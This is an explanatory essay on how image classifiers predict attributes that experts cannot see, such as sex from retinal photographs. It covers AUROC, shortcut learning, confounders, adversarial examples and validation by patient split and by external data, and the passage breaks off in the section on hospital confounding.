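# How neural networks predict from images what experts cannot see, and what this shows about the limits of interpretability

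## Predictions from images that experts cannot make

A neural network can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Eye doctors who look at the same photograph ordinarily do no better than chance. Sex is here a hidden attribute, a fact about the person or the picture that a network predicts from the image but experts do not see in it. Researchers have found other hidden attributes in X-rays, slides of human tissue and ordinary photographs from the web.

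Such predictions interest doctors because they may point to anatomy that nobody has described. They are also a hard test for interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. When a network labels a picture "cat", a researcher can find the ears and whiskers in the picture and judge whether a proposed explanation makes sense. Researchers can't do this when a network predicts a person's sex from an image of the retina, because nobody knows in advance what the right explanation would look like.

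### The retinal study of 2018

The best-known case began as a study of heart disease. A fundus photograph, taken through the pupil, shows the optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels that branch out from it, and the macula (the area responsible for sharp central vision). Since the vessels are visible, a team at Google wondered whether these photographs hold information about a patient's risk of heart disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks to predict risk factors including age, sex, smoking and blood pressure. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in 2018.

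UK Biobank, a research project that follows British volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69, supplied 96,082 training photographs of 48,101 people. EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease, supplied about 1.68 million more, of 236,234 patients. The team held back 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 other patients from EyePACS for testing. The UK Biobank volunteers were about 90% white and mostly free of diabetes, while the EyePACS patients were mostly Hispanic and mostly diabetic.

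The AUROC for predicting sex was 0.97 in both groups (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The other results for the UK Biobank test group ranged from impressive to marginal.

| Attribute | Measure | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUROC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoking | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | average error, years | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure | average error, mmHg | 11.35 | 14.57 |
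| Diastolic blood pressure | average error, mmHg | 6.42 | 7.83 |
| Body mass index | average error | 3.29 | 3.62 |

For the last four rows, the baseline is the error from predicting the group's average for everyone. The age predictions are much better than this baseline, while those for body mass index are barely better. Blood pressure falls in between, but predicted systolic pressure rose with the true value only up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off.

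Doctors had some reason to expect a signal for blood pressure. They can usually recognise the retina of a patient with severe high blood pressure, as Peng (2018), in *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, noted in Google's announcement of the study. For sex they knew of no such sign. Lily Peng, a physician and one of the study's senior authors, later told the story on a podcast, NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Dr. Lily Peng* (2023). An intern was learning to use Google's machine-learning software, and the team picked some labels for practice. Eye disease ought to work. Sex ought to fail, which made it a negative control, a test that a sound experiment should not pass. When the intern reported that the network could predict sex, Peng's reaction was "No, you can't." The team went back through the work and the result stood. (Self-reported happiness, another label they tried, did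 turn out to be unpredictable.)

The disbelief was reasonable, because a negative control that succeeds often means that the answer has leaked into the data unnoticed. Both test groups also came from the sources that had supplied the training data, so the study included no test on data from a new source (external validation). But others also found the signal. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained their own network, again on UK Biobank photographs, and it classified 82.9% of the test images correctly.

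### How an image classifier learns

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. An image classifier performs a long series of calculations that turn this grid into a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for "male". The calculations use adjustable numbers called weights, and the network of Poplin and colleagues had about 22 million of them. The weights are random at the start, so the scores are useless.

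Training changes the weights, one small step at a time. The program computes the score for a photograph, compares it with the label that came with the photograph, and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss. With a label y (1 for a man, 0 for a woman) and a score p, a common choice is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The program then works out, for every weight w, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and replaces w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Suppose the photograph shows a man's eye and the score is 0.30, which gives a loss of 1.20. After the adjustment, the same photograph might score 0.31, with a loss of 1.17. Each gain is tiny, but the training set held almost 1.8 million photographs, and the changes that last are the ones that reduce the loss on many of them.

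A network with 22 million weights could also lower its loss by memorising individual pictures, which would not help it with new patients. Poplin and colleagues therefore set aside part of the training data and stopped training when the network's performance on that part no longer improved. For the final predictions, they averaged the outputs of ten networks.

Nobody in this procedure specifies which features matter, and each image comes with only a one-word label. In older methods, people chose the features, a specialist outlined the optic disc or measured the vessels, and the computer only weighed the results. Here, any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss can end up in the weights, whether or not anatomists have a name for it. So a network can succeed at a task for which its makers would not have known what to measure. They still don't know after training, because the network is stored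 as a file of 22 million numbers, none of them labelled as representing a feature such as the angle of a vein.

### What an AUROC of 0.97 means

AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other.

Take three photographs of men's eyes, with scores for "male" of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three of women's eyes, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a man with a woman. The man at 0.9 outscores all three women, and the men at 0.6 and 0.4 outscore two women each. The man has the higher score in seven pairs out of nine, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

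AUROC is different from the share of correct answers. If everyone scoring above 0.5 counts as male, the same scores put four of the six people in the right group, or 67%. News reports often confuse the two measures. Managed Healthcare Executive's *In AI vs. Humans, AI Can ‘Surpass’ and By Far* (2025) reports that Google's engineers identified the sex of patients 97% of the time. If the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.97 means about 91% correct answers with the best cutoff.

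The gap between accuracy and AUROC can be much wider when one group is much larger than the other. Peng announced that the model could tell a smoker's retina from a non-smoker's 71% of the time, which is correct if it refers to pairs of one smoker and one non-smoker. But only about one in ten people in the test group smoked, so a program that called everybody a non-smoker would be right about 90% of the time and have an AUROC of 0.5.

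### Other hidden attributes

The retina is one case among several. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021; journal version Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) predicted self-reported race from chest X-rays, in which radiologists know of no reliable sign of race. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used tissue slides from 25 organs and reports an average AUROC of 0.828 for predicting a patient's sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for self-reported race.

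Networks can also predict attributes of the image itself, rather than of a person's body. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three large web collections a photograph came from. The network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with an average of 45.4% for twenty machine-learning researchers and 33.3% for guessing.

### Confounders, shortcuts and heat maps

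Because training rewards any helpful pattern, a correct prediction can have an uninteresting cause. A confounder is something that varies with the attribute in the data and could produce the prediction in its place. Peng's example is eye make-up in photographs of the front of the eye, which no standard statistical adjustment covers. Dieck and colleagues report that some ophthalmologists, perhaps not quite seriously, suspected traces of mascara or eyelashes in the retinal photographs too. Disease is a more serious candidate. If an eye disease is more common in one sex, a network that detects the disease will predict sex better than chance. For this reason, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues excluded all photographs of diseased eyes in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023).

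A network that relies on such a cue has found a shortcut, meaning that the cue predicts the label in the available data but is not what the network's makers meant it to use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) stress that networks using shortcuts do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions.

The web photographs show how hard it can be to rule out a shortcut. Liu and He suspected low-level traces, so they retrained their network on images with altered colours, added noise or blur. Accuracy stayed above 75%, and they concluded that such traces were not the main cause. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, because the collections differ in the original size of their images, and resizing an image leaves faint marks that survive noise and blur. Networks could still do well at identifying the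 collection when Saleknia and Sabokrou replaced the photographs with computer-generated patterns that had no content. A result in the original study had already suggested this. A small network with about 7,000 weights reached 72.4%, which would be surprising if the task required understanding what the photographs show.

The most common tool for finding out what a network uses is the heat map, a picture marking the pixels or regions that an attribution method credits with a prediction. Poplin and colleagues made 100 heat maps for each attribute and showed them, shuffled, to three ophthalmologists who did not know which attribute a map belonged to. For sex, the doctors found the optic disc highlighted in 78% of the maps and the vessels in 71%. The maps came from separate, smaller networks than the ones that produced the headline figures. These results narrow the search somewhat, but as Delavari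 and colleagues object, a heat map shows a location without identifying which feature the network used there. In the optic disc, for example, it could be the size, shape, colour or the vessels crossing it.

### Three claims that often run together

People discussing these results often conflate three claims: that experts do not perceive the attribute, that they could not learn to perceive it, and that nobody can say what the network uses. Dieck and colleagues conflate two of these when they conclude that the network's further features "remain unknown or even unconceivable to us".

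There is good evidence that experts do not perceive sex in images of the retina. Alfredo Sadun, chief of ophthalmology at the Doheny Eye Institute, told Managed Healthcare Executive that the best he could hope for was 50%, which is chance. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, reports that 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance and no better than 31 people without any expertise. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because eye doctors have the patient in front of them and have never had a reason to practise identifying sex from the retina.

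People can evidently learn part of the signal with training, which counts against the strong claim that experts cannot learn it. Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online with a short tutorial, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs. The more than 200 people who finished it averaged 54%, barely above chance, but the best reached around 70%. The ophthalmologists in Delavari and colleagues' study improved more. According to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, both they and the non-experts went from 50% to about 66% once they knew which features to look for. Nobody has shown whether people can learn the whole signal, since a low score after one short course may only mean that the course was too short or taught the wrong features.

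Whether researchers can say what a network uses does not depend on what people can see in the images. Anyone can see a cat in a photograph without knowing which features a particular network uses to detect it. People do badly on the web collections, but Saleknia and Sabokrou have a fairly specific account of what the networks pick up there. For predicting sex from retinal photographs, the account is partial, and the gap between people's 66% and the networks' performance gives a rough idea of how much may be missing. The estimate is rough because the people and the networks worked on different photographs, and because a person may know a feature and still misjudge it by eye.

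### From a surprising prediction to an explanation

It helps researchers who want to close that gap to ask first how a signal in an image could go unnoticed through a century and a half of eye examinations, since the answer determines what kind of thing to look for. They can then check whether the prediction is an artefact of a camera, a hospital or a mix of patients, because there is little point in seeking an anatomical explanation for a prediction that fails when the scanner changes.

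If the prediction holds up, investigators can remove information from the image and test whether the network can still make the prediction, as the X-ray study did at length. They can use heat maps to find the regions that matter, measure the anatomy there, and teach people the differences. They can also generate altered versions of a photograph that reverse the prediction, or examine the network's internal activity. These methods give different kinds of answers (a region, a measurement, an altered picture, a direction in a space of activations), and deciding when such answers amount to an explanation requires further argument.

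## Why a network can find signals that experts miss

Experts can miss a signal in an image for several reasons. It may consist of many small differences, each too weak to notice. It may depend on things that human eyes register poorly, such as slight shifts of colour, or on patterns that mean nothing to people. Or nobody may ever have asked the experts to judge the attribute and then told them the right answer. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

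### Adding up weak cues

Suppose that one vessel in the retina tends to be slightly wider in men. Statisticians express such a difference as a separation, d, which is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals in a group vary). With d = 0.25, the groups overlap so much that a random man has a wider vessel than a random woman only 57% of the time, an AUROC of 0.57. A researcher would have to measure about 250 men and 250 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so doctors could easily overlook it.

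Now suppose that a photograph contains n cues of this kind and a network adds them up. The distance between the average man's total and the average woman's is n times d. The spread of the totals grows only by a factor of √n, because a man who is low on one cue is often high on another, and the deviations partly cancel. The total therefore has a separation of

D = nd/√n = d√n.

To turn this into an AUROC, take a random man and a random woman and subtract her total from his. Measured in standard deviations of the totals, the difference follows a bell curve with mean D and standard deviation √2. The chance that it is positive is

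AUROC = Φ(D/√2) = Φ(d√n/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. One cue with d = 0.25 gives Φ(0.18) = 0.57. About 113 such cues give Φ(1.88) = 0.97, the figure that Poplin and colleagues reported for sex. In principle, then, a network could match the retinal result without a single cue that a doctor could use.

The calculation assumes that the cues are independent within each sex, which is unlikely in anatomy. A person with a large eye may well have a large optic disc and wide vessels too. If every pair of cues has the same positive correlation r, the formula becomes

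D² = nd²/(1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, D² approaches d²/r but never exceeds it. With d = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the AUROC cannot exceed about 0.71, the value that ten independent cues would give.

| Number of cues (d = 0.25) | AUROC, r = 0 | AUROC, r = 0.01 | AUROC, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 113 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
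| No limit | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

If the cues have a correlation of even 0.01 with one another, the AUROC stays below 0.97, however many there are. So a very accurate prediction requires either weak cues that are almost uncorrelated or some stronger cues. One cue with d = 1 is as informative as sixteen independent cues with d = 0.25.

The formulas also assume bell curves of equal width, cues of equal strength, and a network that has learned which sex a high reading on each cue suggests. The ceiling also depends on the shared variation pushing every cue in the same direction, towards "male" or towards "female". Suppose instead that a bright exposure raises two readings equally, and that men average higher than women on the first and lower on the second. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the effect of the exposure and keeps the difference between the sexes. A network can learn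 to do this, so correlation between cues does not always reduce its accuracy.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) combined weak cues from real pictures into a feature that was useful for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Goh broke the pictures down into component patterns and kept only those that a small change to the pixels could easily upset. Most of these were fine-grained and nearly useless on their own. Goh then added them up, giving each a plus or minus sign according to whether it leaned towards trucks or frogs. But this way of breaking down pictures produces patterns that are uncorrelated across the data, which is the favourable case for adding up weak cues. Researchers would need to measure whether the known differences between male and female retinas add up equally well.

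### What human vision handles poorly

Some differences are easy to measure but hard for people to see. People judge brightness largely by comparison with the surroundings and are poor at judging absolute levels, whereas a network receives the pixel values. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) used the same three web collections as Liu and He and replaced each photograph with its average colour. A network still identified the right collection 48.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, mainly because YFCC is darker than the other two. Of the 20 people in Liu and He's study, only one listed darkness as a feature of YFCC.

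A network can also detect very faint contrast. Suppose a patch of 100 by 100 pixels is one level brighter (out of 256) in one group than in the other, and random noise shifts each pixel by about ten levels. Nobody could see the difference. But if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the average of the 10,000 pixels varies by only about a tenth of a level, so a program that averages the patch will find the difference easily, unless the tissue itself varies a lot from person to person.

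A display can also discard information before it reaches the eye. Digital X-ray detectors commonly record 4,096 or more levels of grey, while an ordinary monitor shows 256, so sixteen neighbouring levels can end up as one shade. Radiologists can recover these differences by spreading a narrow range of greys across the monitor's full range, but this hides detail outside it. Lost grey levels can explain a network's advantage only if the network received the full data. Many networks train on copies with 256 levels, often at reduced size, so they have less information than the radiologist.

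The best-documented signal of this sort comes from camera lenses. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) gave a network two square patches from the same photograph and trained it to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They hoped that the network would learn about objects, since a person does this task by recognising, for example, a cat's face and ear. They left a gap of half a patch between the two patches and shifted each at random by up to seven pixels, to stop the network from solving the task more easily by matching lines that run from one patch into the other.

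The network still found an easier solution. When Doersch and colleagues searched for patches that it treated as similar, some of the matches had only their position in the photograph in common. The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras the green part of the image is a little smaller than the red and blue parts. This leaves faint green and magenta fringes along edges, which vary with the edge's position relative to the centre of the lens. A network that detects these fringes can work out where each patch came from, which makes the puzzle trivial.

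To confirm this, they trained another network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. Its overall accuracy was "not very high", but on the best 10% of images its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. After they removed the green and magenta differences, which hardly changes how the pictures look, the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321. Picking the best 10% understates the network's error, because some images will come out well by luck. This bias is present both before and after the colour change, so the rise from 0.255 to 0.321 is better evidence than the comparison with guessing the centre.

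Lens fringes also turned up in other training tasks. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) describes a network that could use them to tell pieces of a photograph from shrunken copies of the whole. Showing it grey pictures two-thirds of the time reduced the problem without solving it. People miss such fringes partly because of how human vision works. According to *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017), people see fine detail much better in brightness than in colour. But photographers know about the fringes, and anyone can see them in a sufficiently enlarged picture, so people also miss them partly because they have no reason to look.

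Equipment, settings and later processing leave many other marks in an image, which together make up its acquisition signature. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. For some of these networks, a simple classifier working from the numbers could identify the degree of compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time, although such changes are often too subtle for people to see. The researchers also blanked out the central 95% of each photograph, to hide its subject, and tried to predict which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. With some networks, the classifier was still right more than 30% of the time, against 11% for guessing. No photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could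 not have relied on recognising someone's style.

### Patterns that mean nothing to people

A change too small for people to see can make a network label a photograph of a dog as a frog. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that the changes often act on patterns that help to predict the label, although many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as malfunctions.

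In their definitions, the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature f is any number computed from the picture x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the most damaging small change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

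A sum of weak cues can easily be non-robust. With 113 independent cues, the totals for men and women are far apart, but shifting each cue by a quarter of a standard deviation turns the average man's total into the average woman's.

For their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary classifier. They chose a new category for each training picture, adjusted the pixels slightly until the classifier assigned the picture to that category, and changed the label to match. They chose the new category at random in one version of the experiment and based it on the true category in another, so that, for example, every picture of a dog was labelled "frog". To a person, the resulting training set looks full of mistakes. They then trained a fresh network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified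 version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Training pictures | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Correct on ordinary ImageNet pictures (simplified set) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed labels provide the stronger evidence. If the fresh network had learned from them what dogs look like, it would label dogs as frogs and score close to zero on the test. Instead it got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures right, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that is also present in ordinary pictures.

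The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test the claim. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first but reproduced the main result. But the size of the effect varied. With fixed wrong labels, Nakkiran's networks got 33.2% or 23.7% right, depending on how he limited the changes to the pixels.

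In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the changes contain faint copies of features that people can see. A classifier restricted to ten simple, robust features and trained on the randomly labelled pictures got 23.5% of ordinary pictures right, so some of the accuracy in that version comes from such copies. With fixed wrong labels, the same test gave 6.8%, which is below chance, so faint copies don't explain the accuracy in that version, which is the more important result.

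Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are malfunctions. He constructed changes that fool one particular network but not ten others trained for the same task. Under one of his two limits on the size of the changes, standard adversarial pictures fooled a newly trained network 82.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for his own. When he trained a network on his pictures with fixed wrong labels, it learned to match those labels to the visible content, so it got only 2.8% of ordinary pictures right. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this result and take it as support for their view. The changes that fool many networks also teach a new network something about real pictures, as we would expect if the networks had all found the same patterns in the data.

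It is less clear that these patterns are meaningless to people. Another participant, Eric Wallace, showed that a network can also learn from a different network's mistakes. In reply, the original team gave the example of a network that links green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on such mistakes would learn that green suggests "frog", which is often right, but green is a feature that people recognize too. Nakkiran likewise suggests that the changes that turn a dog into a "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, like the sky. A change can therefore be too small to see even though it alters an ordinary feature. Goh and Nakkiran also criticize the formal definition of a "non-robust feature", because a mixture of a sound feature and a useless, fragile one meets the definition but contains nothing new.

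Later work has not settled the matter. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people asked to guess which labels a computer would give to adversarial images did well above chance on most of them, so those images cannot have been entirely meaningless. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. Any explanation that attributes adversarial examples to the network alone must still account for how a new network could learn to classify real pictures from labels that were all wrong.

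Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. This would be a serious limit, but it holds only for patterns that remain meaningless after someone has isolated and enlarged them, and the experiments did not test that. The experiments also used images of everyday objects, which people recognise without help, so they make it plausible that retinal photographs contain such patterns but do not show that they do.

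### Questions that nobody asks the experts

Each photograph used to train a network comes with the correct answer. Eye doctors and radiologists don't practise guessing sex or race from their images, and nobody would check their guesses if they did. Practice might therefore remove part of the gap between experts and networks, and the web collections could be used to study this outside medicine.

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, devised the task as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve collections used for training and testing image recognition, most of them meant to be as varied as possible. At best it named the right collection 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. On pictures from five of the collections, cropped to show only a car, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for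 guessing. Some of the reasons were obvious from the most typical cars. One collection had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars. Most people in the two researchers' laboratories, who worked in the field, scored above 75%, but on a much easier version of the game. They matched groups of three pictures to their collections, and the pictures were chosen because the classifier found them especially typical.

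Liu and He's human test, in which participants averaged 45.4%, was closer to the network's task. Each participant classified 100 photographs one at a time, with no time limit, and could browse as many labelled training photographs as they liked before each answer. Even with these examples, only two of the 20 participants passed 50%. The 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest.

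However, browsing photographs is a poor substitute for training on them, and nobody browses three million, the number the network learned from. When Liu and He trained a network on only 10,000 photographs per collection, without the random crops and distortions that effectively enlarge a training set, it scored 43.2%, slightly below the people's score. This suggests that much of the network's advantage comes from the number of examples. But Saleknia and Sabokrou also used 10,000 photographs per collection and reached 84% to 87%, though with crops and distortions and with networks that had already learned to classify other photographs. People also have long experience of looking at pictures, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain their low scores.

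To find out which properties of a photograph reveal which collection it came from, Zeng and colleagues kept only one kind of information in every picture and trained a new network on the results.

| What remained of each photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Fine detail, in grey | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Coarse structure, in grey | 70.4% |
| A one-sentence description | 63.8% |
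| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

One AI model described each photograph in a sentence, and a language model then had to name the photograph's collection from the sentence alone. It was right 63.8% of the time, well ahead of the people who saw the photographs. A person looking at a photograph could notice nearly everything such a sentence mentions, so the participants in Liu and He's study evidently missed much of a visible signal, probably because they did not know which contents mattered or how much. Some of their clues were good, such as white backgrounds for the DataComp collection. But six participants took the presence of people as a sign of YFCC, although all three collections contain pictures of people. Feedback on thousands of guesses would correct that sort of error.

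Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that the networks succeed mainly by detecting traces of resizing, and that content matters little. When they shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged it again to the usual 224 by 224, which blurs the traces of the original size, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Networks trained only on the difference between each photograph and a resized copy reached 88–89%, higher than networks trained on the photographs themselves. Saleknia and Sabokrou also had a program sort the photographs into three groups by content, without telling it about the collections. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, and they concluded that the real differences in content are small.

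The blurring experiment is good evidence that resizing matters, but the other two experiments are weaker. Subtracting a resized copy leaves outlines and fine texture as well as traces of resizing, so the difference images still have content. The sorting experiment is weak because a program that groups pictures without labels picks up the largest differences between them and can miss a smaller one that is just as real. Retinal photographs sorted into two groups this way might well divide by brightness or pigmentation, even though they also contain information about sex. When given labels, a simple classifier using the same measurements of content identified the collection 67% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou would attribute this to leftover traces of resizing, which those measurements do contain, but it is hard to see how such traces could remain after an image is converted into a sentence.

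Both effects are probably real. Content alone identifies the collection in about two-thirds of cases, and traces of resizing help with many of the others. Neither set of experiments shows how much a network trained on the full photographs relies on content or on resizing traces. A network can identify the collection fairly well from outlines, fine detail or written descriptions alone, so one that uses any of these may gain little from the others. A researcher who finds a cue sufficient for a prediction therefore still has to show that the network uses it.

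## Checking that the prediction is real and not a trace of equipment or hospital

A high AUROC shows only that something in the images correlates with the attribute in the test data. It may be anatomy, the scanner, the hospital, or another picture of the same patient in the training set. To exclude causes other than anatomy, researchers can start with the easier checks, which are to keep each patient's images together when dividing the data, test the network on images from elsewhere, and show the same images to experts. They can then do the more laborious work of testing the network within a single hospital, on a single device and among patients with the same diagnosis.

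### Splitting the data by patient

Hospitals often hold several images of one patient, so splitting the images at random will put some patients in both the training set and the test set. The branching of the retinal vessels differs from person to person and stays much the same for years. A network could therefore memorize an eye's vessel pattern together with the patient's sex, and score well on new photographs of the same eye without having learned how men's and women's eyes differ in general.

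When photographs are divided at random, almost every test photograph can show someone who is also in the training set. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, used 172,170 retinal photographs of 9,956 adults in Singapore, about 17 per person, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. If they had drawn that fifth at random from the photographs, the chance that a test photograph of someone with 17 photographs had no companion in the training set would have been 0.2¹⁶, less than one in a hundred billion. They divided the data by person instead, and the network still predicted sex, with an AUROC of 0.87 per photograph and 0.94 per person. This gap matters when comparing networks, because one scored per person from many photographs will look better than one scored on single photographs, even if it has learned nothing more.

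### Testing on images from elsewhere

When data are split by patient, both parts still come from the same cameras and clinics. External validation tests the network on images from different ones. In 2021, a group of clinicians did this for a network that predicts sex from retinal photographs. They trained it on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, using a Google service that requires no programming. On photographs of other UK Biobank participants, the network reached an AUROC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% correctly. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, it classified 78.6% correctly.

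The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error for 252 photographs is about five percentage points. But both the camera and the patients had changed. The network was right on 69.4% of the 108 Moorfields photographs with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula, and on 85.4% of the other 144, which is close to the UK Biobank figure. So disease seems to account for most of the drop and the new camera for little of it. The clinicians inferred that the network relies on the fovea. That is plausible, though eyes with foveal disease may also have changes elsewhere in the retina or give cloudier pictures.

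This was a fairly easy test because Topcon made both cameras, both groups of patients lived in Britain, and nobody could check whether some people belonged to both groups, since the data were anonymous.

The clinicians also ran the network on 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected because they could not see the disc, vessels and macula well enough. It was right on 77.0% of them. The signal may lie partly in coarse features that even a bad photograph captures, but some of it may also lie outside the anatomy, which would be a reason to keep checking.

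A network can pass an external test and still rely on a confounder, if the confounder is present in both the training and the test images. For example, if traces of eye make-up show up in the photographs at all, they would do so in London as well as in Singapore. Failing the test does not prove that the original signal was spurious either, since the network may have learned real anatomical features that a different camera records differently.

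Some failures are much easier to interpret. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often built training sets by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of everyone else from another, so the source of an X-ray determined its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on such data and found AUROCs close to 1 on new images from the same collections, but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. They traced part of the problem to lettering on the X-rays and the position of the patients' shoulders.

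*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* gives an even plainer example. One network was trained to separate COVID-19 X-rays from normal ones. All the normal X-rays came from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. When the network was tested with normal X-rays from a different collection, it put nearly every image in the same class and was right 48% of the time. Most likely it had learned to recognise the NIH collection, which didn't help on a test without NIH images.

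### Giving experts the same images

Researchers can call an attribute hidden only if experts cannot identify it from the same images that the network received. Betzler and colleagues shrank their photographs to 300 by 300 pixels, so an ophthalmologist who sees a full-size photograph has more detail than the network had. An ophthalmologist who sees a single photograph has less information than a network that scores all of a person's photographs. Experts may also spot a giveaway in the images, such as a ruler beside a mole.

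A much-disputed study of faces included a comparison of this kind. Wang and Kosinski (2018) tested whether a network could tell gay from heterosexual people in photographs from a dating site. Shown one photograph of each person, the network picked the gay man out of a pair 81% of the time and the gay woman 71% of the time. (These figures are AUROCs, not the share of individuals classified correctly.) People who judged the same photographs scored 61% for men and 54% for women. Wang and Kosinski argued that part of the signal lay in the shape of the face, which they linked to a theory about hormones before birth.

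Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) replied that the network could have relied on how people present themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and heterosexual people differed on average in their use of make-up, glasses and facial hair. Holding a phone low to take a photograph also makes the jaw look larger, which can be mistaken for a difference in bone structure. Using seven yes-or-no questions about things like eyeshadow and glasses, they could tell which woman in a pair was gay 70% of the time, about as well as the network had done from one photograph.

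Leuner (2019) repeated the study with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. The prediction held up, at 68% for men and 77% for women. The study also reports that deliberate changes to a person's make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle did not overturn the prediction, which counts against the simplest version of the reply. But a network that received only heavily blurred faces still reached 63% for men and 72% for women. Such pictures retain little except colour and brightness, which depend on lighting, cameras and time spent outdoors as well as on the face. The prediction is therefore real, at least in dating photographs, but the claim about face shape remains unproven. People did worse than the network on the same pictures, even though some of the cues may have been ordinary ones such as eyeshadow.

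### When the hospital gives the answer away

Suppose two hospitals have the same number of patients. Group 1 makes up 80% of the patients in hospital A and 20% in hospital B. A network recognises the hospital from the image and gives every patient from A a score of 1 and every patient from B a 0, without having learned anything about the groups.

The AUROC is the chance that a random member of group 1 scores higher than a random member of group 0, with ties counting half. The member of group 1 comes from hospital A with probability 0.8, and the member of group 0 comes from hospital B with probability 0.8, so the member of group 1 scores higher in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. Both come from the same hospital, and therefore tie, in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. Within either hospital every pair ties, so the AUROC there is 0.50.

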